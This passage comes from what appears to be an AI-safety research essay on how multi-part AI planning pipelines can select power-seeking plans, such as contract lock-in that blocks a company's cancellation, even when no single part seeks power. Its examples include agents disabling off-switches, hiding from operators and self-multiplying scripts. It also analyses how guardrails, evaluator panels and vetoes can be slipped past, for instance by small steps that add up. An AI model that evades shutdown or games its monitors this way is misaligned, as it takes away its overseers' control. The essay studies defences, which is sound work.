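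Best-of-k has a similar guarantee. The selected plan is one of the k drawn, so its expected harm can't exceed the total expected harm of all k, which is k times that of a single draw. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore have the same worst-case limit. But the quantilizer selects plans that score higher on the criterion, on average. If no two plans tie, its selected plan is at the 95th percentile on average, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10.

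*When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that this advantage is general. Suppose that no action's probability may exceed some multiple of its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility possible within that limit, because it raises each action's probability to the limit, starting with the best action, until the total reaches 1, and gives the remaining actions none. In the factory example, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 selects the lock-in plan 10% of the time and the reserve plan otherwise. This is worth about 0.84 to the company, more than best-of-k achieves with any number of draws.

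A pipeline can approximate a quantilizer without training a new model. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing many samples from the safe distribution and picking at random among the best of them. If a system draws 1,000 plans and chooses at random from the top 100, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single draw. If it always takes the best plan, the limit is 1,000 times. The limit depends on the fraction of plans the system keeps, not the number it draws. Training a model to act as a quantilizer is harder, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organization, calls it an open problem.

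Quantilizing also partly addresses the worry about building a maximizer. MIRI notes that if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, even if it would score very well. But handing a task to an AI agent is now a common step in a plan, so a proposer that imitates current practice might suggest it often. The protection would then depend on how often the proposer suggests an agent with no limits on its methods.

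### Why the theorem about larger sets still holds

Turner and Tadepalli's proof that quantilizers favor larger sets of outcomes assumes that all plans are equally likely. Taylor's bound applies to any base distribution but guarantees little if that distribution is already dangerous, so the two results are compatible even though they seem to conflict.

In the site example, a proposer that draws each of the 22 plans with equal probability already draws a credit plan about 91% of the time, and quantilizing leaves this figure unchanged on average over all rankings. When q is 0.1, Taylor's bound is ten times 91%, which is above 100%, so it doesn't limit how often a credit plan is chosen.

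Suppose the proposer suggests a credit plan only once in 1,000 draws. With q at 0.1, the system then selects a credit plan at most 1% of the time, however the 22 plans are ranked. This is consistent with the theorem because the plans are no longer equally likely.

An agent that chooses among options with equal probability can still do well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its world. A quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one with equal probability from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. It does well when false rewards are rare enough. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the states have false rewards, the best threshold for the paper's guarantee is 0.9. But if there are enough states with false rewards to fill the whole group that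 reaches the threshold, the paper's result guarantees nothing about how well the agent does.

A moderately cautious proposer may not be enough either. In the earlier example with one low-power plan and two high-power plans, the proposer wrote high-power plans 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never selects a high-power plan if the low-power plan ranks first, does so half the time if it ranks second, and always does if it ranks last. The average is 50%, higher than best-of-10's 35%. If high-power plans made up only 0.1% of the proposals, the average would be 0.5% and the worst case 1%. The quantilizer's protection is useful when dangerous plans are much rarer than q.

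### Repeated choices and very hard tasks

MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. The limit of 1/q applies to each choice, so the limits multiply when a system makes a series of choices. If a proposer independently suggests extra borrowing in 10% of months, it will suggest borrowing five months in a row about once in 100,000 cases. If borrowing always scores highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 that chooses month by month will borrow every month. A quantilizer that chose among complete five-month plans would borrow in all five months at most once in 10,000 cases.

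A pipeline that quantilizes complete plans therefore keeps more of the protection than one that quantilizes each step. But executors often have to make further choices that the plan left open. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes, the model of sequential decisions behind the original power-seeking theorems. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the extension isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

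Gentler selection can also make a system much less useful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considers having systems optimize less strongly for their targets. It doesn't expect the gain in safety to be worth the loss in usefulness, because weaker optimization restricts all of a system's planning and execution, including the harmless parts.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. With the factory proposer, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 scores about 0.86 on average, compared with 0.78 for a single draw and 0.90 for the highest-scoring plan, so it gets two-thirds of the possible improvement. But the limit on harmful plans applies equally to excellent ones. If only one in a million of a proposer's plans would achieve whole-brain emulation, the same quantilizer would pick a working plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. To succeed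 regularly, it would need a q of about one in a million, and Taylor's bound would then allow up to a million times the proposer's usual rate of harm. For the tasks Bensinger has in mind, a quantilizer would need a proposer that either writes dangerous plans extremely rarely or writes working plans much more often.

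## How a pipeline can seek power when none of its parts does

Drawing more plans or using a stricter selection rule can make a pipeline much more likely to pick a power-seeking plan, even though neither change gives any part a new aim. The pipeline as a whole might therefore favor power even if its proposer, evaluator and executors do not. Checking this requires defining what it means for each part not to seek power.

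### Three parts that don't seek power

In the sense used here, a proposer doesn't seek power if it has no stake in which plan is chosen. It writes the kinds of plans people usually write for such requests, and would write them just as often if the evaluator used a different criterion. An evaluator doesn't seek power if its criterion doesn't reward power and its scores are honest forecasts, which would be the same whether or not anyone was going to act on the plan. An executor doesn't seek power if it completes its assigned step within its budget, acquires nothing beyond what the step needs, and stops when told to.

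The factory pipeline can meet all these conditions. With the same mix of proposals (90% direct, 9% reserve and 1% lock-in), taking the best of 100 plans still selects the lock-in plan 63% of the time. The executors then sign the contracts, as they would have signed any others.

If the system breaks ties at random among the plans it has drawn, changing only one part gives the following results.

| Change | Chance of picking the lock-in plan |
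| --- | --- |
| None | 63% |
| The proposer never writes termination fees | 0% |
| The evaluator ignores the risk of cancellation | 10% |
| The selection rule picks one of the 100 plans at random | 1% |

So no single part produces the 63%. The proposer occasionally supplies an unusual idea, the evaluator correctly gives it credit, and the selection rule picks it whenever it appears.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as having *functional agency* if it generates actions toward some objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. In the factory pipeline, the proposer and executors generate the actions, and the evaluator represents how they lead to outcomes. The pipeline also adapts, because the lock-in plan's lead over the reserve plan grows or shrinks with the risk of cancellation.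 It picks the fees because they prevent cancellation, much as an agent that wanted the factory would.

Functional agency comes in degrees. Miehling and colleagues credit even a single language model with some of it, so the parts of a pipeline may have some too. A system can meet their definition without choosing its own goals, because the definition concerns only the choice of means. The account of agentic planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for a planner made of many interacting systems that don't plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for groups with goals or capabilities that no member has.

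### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose a version of the lock-in plan uses no termination fees. Instead, one executor signs a supply contract that the company can cancel only with a project board's consent. Another executor fills the board with people from the contractors because they know the work. Together, the two steps let people who would lose work if the project ended decide whether the company can cancel. Neither step would do this alone, because a board of the company's own managers would consent whenever the company asked, and a board of contractors would have no say over cancellation if no contract required its consent.

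Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that a system can reach a forbidden capability even when none of its parts can reach it alone. In Spera's model, each part has some capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities together produce a new one. In the smallest example, one part has capability A, another has capability B, and A and B together produce a forbidden capability, C. Testing the parts separately would reveal nothing wrong, because neither can reach C without the other. This result requires a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, any capability the combined system could reach would already be reachable by one of its parts.

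Spera works for a company with a provisional patent on methods for checking such combinations. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new, and security researchers have studied for decades how separately harmless permissions can combine into unauthorized access. In 900 records from public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, Spera found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that rules with several inputs are common, though it doesn't show that many of them are dangerous.

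Two other papers make broader claims. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) rejects the assumption that safe components combine into safe systems when language models deliberate in sequence or pool their judgments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) extends the point to societies of people and AI systems.

Spera's theorem concerns the outcomes a system can reach, and most systems can reach many bad outcomes that they will never select. In the board example, scoring and selection make the bad outcome likely. If the proposer puts both steps into one plan, for whatever reason, the evaluator will rate that plan above the reserve plan because it makes cancellation less likely. The executors then receive two routine jobs. An executor that would have objected to the whole plan may have no reason to object to its own step, and dividing the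 work into small tasks makes the executor less likely to see the rest of the plan.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a formal safety argument for one part of a larger system. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a *Predictor*, a model that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish established facts from records that someone claimed something, so the Predictor learns to explain what people write, including statements of their goals, without learning to imitate it.

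Nothing in training, including the objective, the model updates and the choice among saved versions, may favor one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause once people used them. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. It might correctly predict that publishing a forecast will move a market, but training never rewards it for moving the market.

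Self-fulfilling forecasts show why this matters. Suppose the system publishes the chance that one of the factory's suppliers will go bankrupt, and the supplier's lenders react to the forecast. If the system publishes 10%, the risk stays at 10%. If it publishes 80%, the lenders panic and the risk rises to 80%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding code, which they call the *Scaffold*. The Scaffold has to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast less likely to lead to harm.

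The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *Guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the system withholds the answer. In a system that takes actions, the Guardrail can check proposed actions in a similar way.

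A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers have set. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be computed directly in practice, but they argue that both should be small.

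They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, the Guardrail of a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

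Choosing the lock-in plan requires no mistakes. If a perfectly honest Predictor replaced the factory's evaluator, it would give the three plans the same scores, and code that picked the highest score would still pick the lock-in plan. The argument for a small R is that errors are unlikely to line up by accident, but correct answers can line up if the selection rule always chooses the plan that is hardest to stop.

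Bengio and colleagues leave this possibility open. They note that a Scaffold may call on an untrusted agent as well as the Guardrail, so the overall system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not." Their argument does not cover the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor, and they leave systems of several interacting Predictors to future work. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, also excludes agentic systems and describes them as a direction of LawZero's current research. A LawZero overview lists affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency. The executors in a pipeline supply the affordances, and a rule that always takes the plan most likely to open the factory supplies something close to goal-directedness.

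The guarantee would still help the people running a pipeline. If they knew the evaluator wasn't skewing its forecasts to steer the choice, they could look for the cause of a bad choice in the criterion, the supply of plans and the selection rule, which are easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network. But an auditor might see nothing wrong with an explicit criterion like "pick the plan most likely to open on time".

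### Ten approvals that add up

The Guardrail could block the lock-in plan if its designers listed the loss of the company's freedom to cancel as a harm. The Scientist AI paper gives similar examples, including actions that reduce people's ability to shut a system down and a concentration of resources beyond a set limit. But the Guardrail may produce different results for a complete plan and for its separate steps.

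Suppose that, before anyone signs anything, there is a 1% chance that the company will end up unable to cancel. A plan calls for ten contracts, each of which raises the log-odds of that result by 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, every contract passes. But each contract multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so all ten multiply them by about 55, and the probability rises from 1% to about 36%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up this way, so they set a separate limit for the whole deployment. Their argument assumes that even a perfectly accurate Predictor behind the Guardrail would stay within that limit, and they say this needs checking for each harm and kind of deployment. One remedy they suggest is to divide the total allowance among the releases. If the allowance were 1, each of the ten contracts would get 0.1, and none would pass.

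In a pipeline, the complete plan exists before anyone signs the first contract, so a simpler option is to check all ten contracts together. That check would show an increase of 4, eight times the threshold. It works only if the plan specifies the contracts, since executors that choose their own along the way could still reach the same total.

The project board needs a different check because nearly all of the increase may come with the second step, when an executor fills the board with contractors. A Guardrail that knew about the contract already signed could notice this jump, but one that judged each step without its history could miss it. The ten contracts each add only 0.4, so knowing the history isn't enough to stop them. Stopping them takes a running total or a check of the whole plan.

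### Averaging scores and sharing mistakes

The independent critics in Drexler's scheme work well against mistakes that differ from one critic to the next, but less well against a preference that all the critics share.

Suppose each evaluator's score is 0.3 times a plan's power plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluators needn't value power for its own sake, because the 0.3 could simply reflect how much power helps plans succeed. Now compare two plans that differ only in that one has one more unit of power. With n evaluators, the higher-power plan leads by 0.3 on average, and the noise in the difference between the plans' average scores has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The higher-power plan therefore wins with probability

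Φ(0.3 × √(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. This gives about 58% with one evaluator and about 86% with 25. Averaging cancels the noise but leaves the shared 0.3 untouched.

Majority voting has a similar effect. If 25 evaluators each prefer the higher-power plan with probability 58%, independently of one another, a majority will prefer it about 80% of the time. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The same arithmetic strengthens any shared leaning, whether or not it is correct.

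Real AI evaluators are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time.

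Kohli summarizes this with a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Established methods of combining the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel whose judges err independently.

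The next table applies the same correlation to the noise in the power example.

| Evaluators | Higher-power plan wins, independent noise | Higher-power plan wins, correlated noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 68% | 62% |
| 25 | 86% | 63% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% |

The lower figures in the last column are not very reassuring, because the panel's choices there depend more on shared mistakes, which also make it worse at recognizing a good plan. Kohli didn't test judgments about power, and the correlation between evaluators of long plans could be higher or lower.

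*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models, and finds that mixing model families under a shared prompt doesn't by itself make the errors independent. It also finds that many judges favor answers padded with extra text, a bias that was smaller in stronger judges but didn't disappear. A preference for padding has little to do with power, but it shows that several evaluators can share a bias, which averaging their scores would not remove.

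### Giving one evaluator a veto

Suppose one of the 25 evaluators specializes in detecting excess power and subtracts 3 points for each unit of power, while the other 24 still add 0.3 each. If the evaluators have equal, independent noise and the system averages their scores, the higher-power plan still wins about 72% of the time. The specialist would have to subtract 7.2 points per unit to cancel the points the other 24 add.

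A veto makes much better use of the specialist. Suppose the specialist can reject any plan it scores below −1.5. If one plan has a power of 0 and the other has a power of 1, it rejects the first about 7% of the time and the second about 93% of the time. The number of other evaluators no longer matters, because they can't outvote a rejection. Rajasekaran's coding system at Anthropic similarly required a minimum score on every criterion.

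The veto depends on how well the specialist recognizes power. If it subtracted only 0.3 points per unit of power and rejected plans that scored below −0.15, it would block 56% of the higher-power plans and 44% of the lower-power ones. Giving every evaluator a veto wouldn't help if they all shared the original preference, because none of them would count power against a plan.

Sampling more plans also weakens a veto. If the proposer wrote ten different higher-power plans, and the specialist's errors on them were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one got through. That plan would then have a scoring advantage over the rest. Adding specialists would catch more of these plans but also reject more good ones. If 25 specialists with independent errors each had a veto, a lower-power plan would survive all of them only about 18% of the time.

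### Whether selection amounts to a drive

A pipeline can pick a power-seeking plan without wanting power. An agent that wanted power might look for another route if someone blocked the first one, or hide what it was doing. A pipeline that starts afresh with each request does neither. If the company dislikes termination fees, it can change the criterion, and no part of the pipeline has a reason to resist. This is an advantage over a single agent with lasting goals.

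The advantage shrinks if the pipeline revises rejected plans, as Rajasekaran's coding system revises failed work. If the evaluator rejected a termination fee, the next draft might use a project board instead. The system could keep revising until a version passed, which from the outside would look much like an agent's persistence, even if no part aimed to take away the company's freedom to cancel.

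One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* rejects the essay's claim that agency is independent of the power to optimize, calling it false under any reasonable definition of either. If the commenter is right, a pipeline that searches hard enough to be dangerous may also count as an agent, but the company would owe the same termination fee whatever we call the system.

### A person at the end, with the plans in view

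A person who makes the final choice could take the reserve plan. But a choice conveys little about what the person wants. Picking one of three plans gives at most about 1.6 bits. One reader of Drexler's post calculated that even a choice among four billion proposals would give only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task would take kilobytes. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the proposer. The reader suggested that people compare successive drafts instead, because each comparison would add information.

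A person also chooses only from the plans the system shows them. If the factory pipeline drew 1,000 plans and showed the three with the highest scores, all three would be lock-in plans more than 99% of the time, unless the system removed near-duplicates. The person could reject the whole list and ask for another, but only if they noticed the problem.

*Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* describes a case in which inspection works. A person asks a language model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model returns a short script. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code. The person reads the script, sees no clear limit on what it might do, and doesn't run it. In another version of the story, the person runs it. The programs multiply, write improved versions of themselves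 and start to coordinate, and the best-organized group shuts the others down.

The model has no goals in either version, and the outcome depends on whether the person runs the script. The essay concedes that the person would find it harder to decline if an intelligent agent were trying to get them to run it. This supports Drexler's view that it is safer to have a proposer with no stake in the plans write them out.

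But the script is only a few lines long, while a factory plan could involve hundreds of contracts, and the danger might lie in how two of them interact. Spera gives some grounds for optimism, because once somebody has listed the rules by which capabilities combine, a fast algorithm can find everything a given set of them can reach. An inspector could use it to check a complete plan, but only if somebody had already thought to write a rule connecting a consent clause to board membership.

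### Organizations that defend their goals

Drexler expects pipelines to be easy to redirect because their planning models treat goals as prompts. One reader of the original post replied that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The reader added that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part is ethical, as in a misaligned corporation made up of good people. Dividing work among several parts therefore doesn't show that a system will accept new goals, and the reader wanted an analysis of particular designs.

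The comparison with corporations fits less well when a pipeline's proposer keeps no memory and gains nothing from its plans. Employees may defend a corporation's goals because they would lose their jobs if those goals changed, and a corporation keeps records, habits and alliances from year to year. Such a proposer has no similar reason to defend its plans.

Even if no part of the pipeline seeks power, its plan can give people a reason to. Once construction begins, the factory's contractors, lenders and staff all stand to lose if the company cancels, and they can resist a cancellation long after the pipeline has finished its work.

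## Limits on budgets, deadlines and gained power

A company that wants to stay free to cancel could have its evaluator penalize anything that makes canceling harder. In the factory example, a penalty of more than 0.045 for the termination fees is enough, but only someone who already knows about the fees can set it. A more general penalty would have to cover forms of power that nobody had thought to list.

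### What a deadline removes

Suppose a plan can include a machine that costs 10 units and returns 2 units a day. The machine takes five days to recover its cost, so buying it yields a net gain only if more than five days remain. The purchase loses 2 units if four days are left and gains 50 if 30 days are left.

A later deadline also leaves time to reinvest. One machine earns enough to buy a second in five days, and the two together earn enough for a third in another two and a half days. Buying more machines is worthwhile until five days before the deadline. Doubling the time can therefore much more than double what a plan acquires.

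Deadlines do less to discourage plans from guarding against interference. The factory's criterion already has a deadline, and the lock-in plan still scores highest. A shorter project reduces the gain from preventing cancellation. If the company has a 0.5% chance of cancelling each month, preventing cancellation adds about 0.044 to the reserve plan's score over ten months but only 0.009 over two. If arranging the fees lowered the score by 0.01, including them would still raise the score overall in the longer project but not in the shorter one.

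A tight deadline can also make reserves more valuable. A transformer that arrives a month late does no harm if the schedule has two months to spare, so a later opening date might make the second supplier unnecessary.

After the deadline, the criterion gives a plan no credit for either keeping or giving up what it has gained. If the factory opens within a year, a one-year supply contract and a twenty-year contract can get the same score. The criterion would favor the shorter contract only if it penalized commitments that outlast the project.

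### What a budget counts

A budget limits what a plan spends, which can differ greatly from what the plan controls. Suppose the company allows $100 million. One plan spends $95 million on the factory. Another spends $5 million arranging an outside loan of $200 million, which leaves the project with $295 million. Both plans are within a budget that counts only the company's own money. A limit on the total the project controls at any one time would rule out the second plan.

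The termination fees are harder to count, because the company pays nothing when it signs. An evaluator might enter the expected payment. If the fee is $60 million and the company has a 5% chance of cancelling, that comes to $3 million. But the fee itself makes cancelling less likely. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the expected payment is $60,000, so the more a fee deters the company from cancelling, the less it adds to the plan's estimated cost. Counting the full $60 million against the budget avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with a seat on the project board or a favor from a local official, which may have no price.

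### When optimizing under costs makes plans smaller

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that stronger optimization can make AI systems safer if their tasks are bounded, because optimizing anything for a task constrains it. A race car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Drexler expects optimization to reduce risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes both resource use and effects outside the task.

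The factory's spare transformers show how a penalty on resources can work. Suppose the first spare cuts the risk of a shortage from 10% to 3%, the second cuts it to 1%, and the third to 0.5%. Added in turn to the direct plan, they raise its score by about 0.060, 0.017 and 0.004. If there is no penalty, the best plan includes all three and any others that reduce the risk at all. If the penalty is 0.01 per spare, the best plan includes two. A more thorough search would find this stopping point more reliably, which supports Drexler's argument.

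The argument is weaker when gaining power takes few resources and helps with the task. Drexler allows that a system serving other systems might perform tasks nobody knows about, but says those tasks "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." Termination fees take few resources and serve the objective, so a charge for resources would leave them in the plan, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find them.

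Drexler's other penalty, for effects outside the task, could remove the fees if the evaluator counted the company's loss of freedom as one of those effects. Drexler suggests using AI models trained to predict what people would approve of, but these models could also miss one clause in a long contract.

Much of Drexler's argument concerns how developers build AI systems. For example, it is wasteful to give a translation system the ability to plan a vehicle's route. Drexler adds that a system with few resources for planning outside its task has less scope to form perverse plans. In a pipeline, this limit would restrict the proposer. But contracts are part of building a factory, so a proposer kept strictly to its task could still think of the fees.

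### Charging for changes in ability

*Attainable utility preservation* puts a price on power without listing the forms it can take. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it for agents whose reward function might be wrong. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

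adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the same figure if it does nothing for one step. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

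The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also be able to pursue the right one once its designers work out what that is. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

The formula can also score complete plans. Suppose a project office carries out the factory plan, and the two auxiliary goals are building a bakery and building a warehouse. If the office does nothing, it has a 0.50 chance of achieving each goal. The direct plan spends some money and lowers both chances to 0.45. The reserve plan's credit raises both to 0.65, and the lock-in plan raises them to 0.68 because the office is also safe from cancellation. The absolute changes add up to 0.10 for the direct plan, 0.30 for the reserve plan and 0.36 for the lock-in plan, and the divisor is 1.

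| Plan | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.703 |
| Reserve | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.654 |
| Lock-in | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.659 |

The lock-in plan scores highest until λ reaches about 0.5, and then the direct plan does. The reserve plan never scores highest, although the company may like it best. The credit is fairly harmless, but it accounts for most of the penalty because it greatly changes what the office can do. The termination fees add only a little to that change, since the company was unlikely to cancel anyway.

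The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues include gains to deter the agent from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being turned off, hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to hiding.

### Early tests in small worlds

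Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in 2019 on five tiny grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate permanently into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt where it would break, and stopping a pallet that the agent should have left alone. The table shows which agents got the best outcome in each world. All the penalized agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

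| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Charged only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it interferes with the pallet to keep things as they were. If the penalty uses a world in which the agent never acted, the vase would have broken there, so the agent rescues it for the reward and then puts it back to break. The full version avoids both problems by comparing, at each step, acting with not acting from that point.

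Even this comparison must extend far enough into the future. In the off-switch world, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first, it can still act at the second, so disabling the switch immediately hardly changes what it can achieve. With staying on as the only auxiliary goal, Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling the switch at just 1. If the comparison instead runs until the shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount rate of 0.996. A version of the agent that learned by trial and error, without looking ahead, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

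But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, which left a negative reward of 1 − λ.

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. The side effects were disturbances to green cells, which did not affect its reward. A single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, was enough to produce a useful penalty.

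In the task with randomly appearing cells, the penalized agent caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalized agent and earned 111% of its reward. In a simpler version without those cells, it caused 28% of the side effects and again earned more than the unpenalized agent. On a harder task with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less than the unpenalized agent. On the fourth task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

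These experiments mostly measured damage to the surroundings, and only the off-switch world tested anything close to power-seeking. In the 2022 dissertation that collects this work, Turner says the work offers a way to reduce an agent's impact, but not a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

### Setting the weight from experience

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to systems that have evaluators but no list of auxiliary goals. Each evaluator scores every available action and a cautious baseline action, such as handing the decision to a person. An action's penalty is the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's, summed across evaluators. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

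It then adjusts λ after each choice:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the choice turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of bad outcomes the operator will accept, and η scales each adjustment to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 good outcomes to undo one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the evaluators always score it differently from the alternatives.

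They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labeled ethical violations such as theft and betrayal. Five evaluators built on a smaller model each checked for one kind of problem. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned 54 points on average. With target rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the actual rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, and the agent earned 39.5, 49 and 55.5 points. The method also kept fairly close to its targets in a coding test. Neither experiment focused on power.

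How large λ has to be depends on whether the evaluators detect the problem. Suppose the reserve plan is the baseline. The lock-in plan's advantage is 0.045, so if the evaluators' scores for the two plans differ by 0.3 in total, a λ of 0.15 is enough to stop the lock-in plan. If the scores differ by only 0.01, λ has to be 4.5, which would also rule out many harmless changes to the plan.

The system also has to detect its mistakes. A company that builds one factory a year might not find out for several years that it had signed away its freedom to cancel, and λ would keep falling until then. Overman and Bayati note that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

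### Power that the task needs, and power that goes to someone else

A penalty on power lowers a plan's score even when the task requires a lot of power. This is a smaller problem when every workable plan needs that power, because the penalty then lowers all of their scores. Suppose any plan for a steel mill needs credit that adds 0.5 to the penalty, and a plan with that credit has a 0.9 chance of success. With the penalty weighted by λ = 0.67, the plan scores 0.565, which is still much better than doing nothing. Extra credit that added 0.1 to the penalty and 0.02 to the chance of success would lower the score, so the best plan includes only the credit the mill needs.

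The problem comes from using one weight for every request. A much larger project might add 1.5 to the penalty, and with the same λ and chance of success, it would score below zero, so the pipeline would recommend doing nothing. The company could compare each plan with an ordinary plan for the same kind of project, but it would then ignore any power the ordinary plan gains.

A more serious gap is that the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. In the factory, the project office could arrange for a contractor to take out the loan and hold the right to block a cancellation. The office's chances of building a bakery or a warehouse might hardly change, so the penalty would be close to zero. A pipeline widens this gap because the power a plan creates can end up with an executor, a supplier or a bank, and it isn't obvious whose abilities the evaluator should measure.

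One answer is to measure the abilities of the people the system is supposed to serve, because a company loses the same freedom whether its project office or a contractor takes it away.

### Scoring plans by the power they leave people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI system whose whole objective is human power. The system doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the chance that the person would achieve it if they had that goal, given how people really behave. The person's power is

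log₂ (sum over possible goals of C²)

where C is that chance, reduced somewhat for delay. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has two bits of power. Squaring the chances favors reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth nothing.

For the factory, we treat the company as one person with two possible goals, to have a working factory on the date or not to have one. We assume the termination fees are too large for the company to pay, and we ignore delay.

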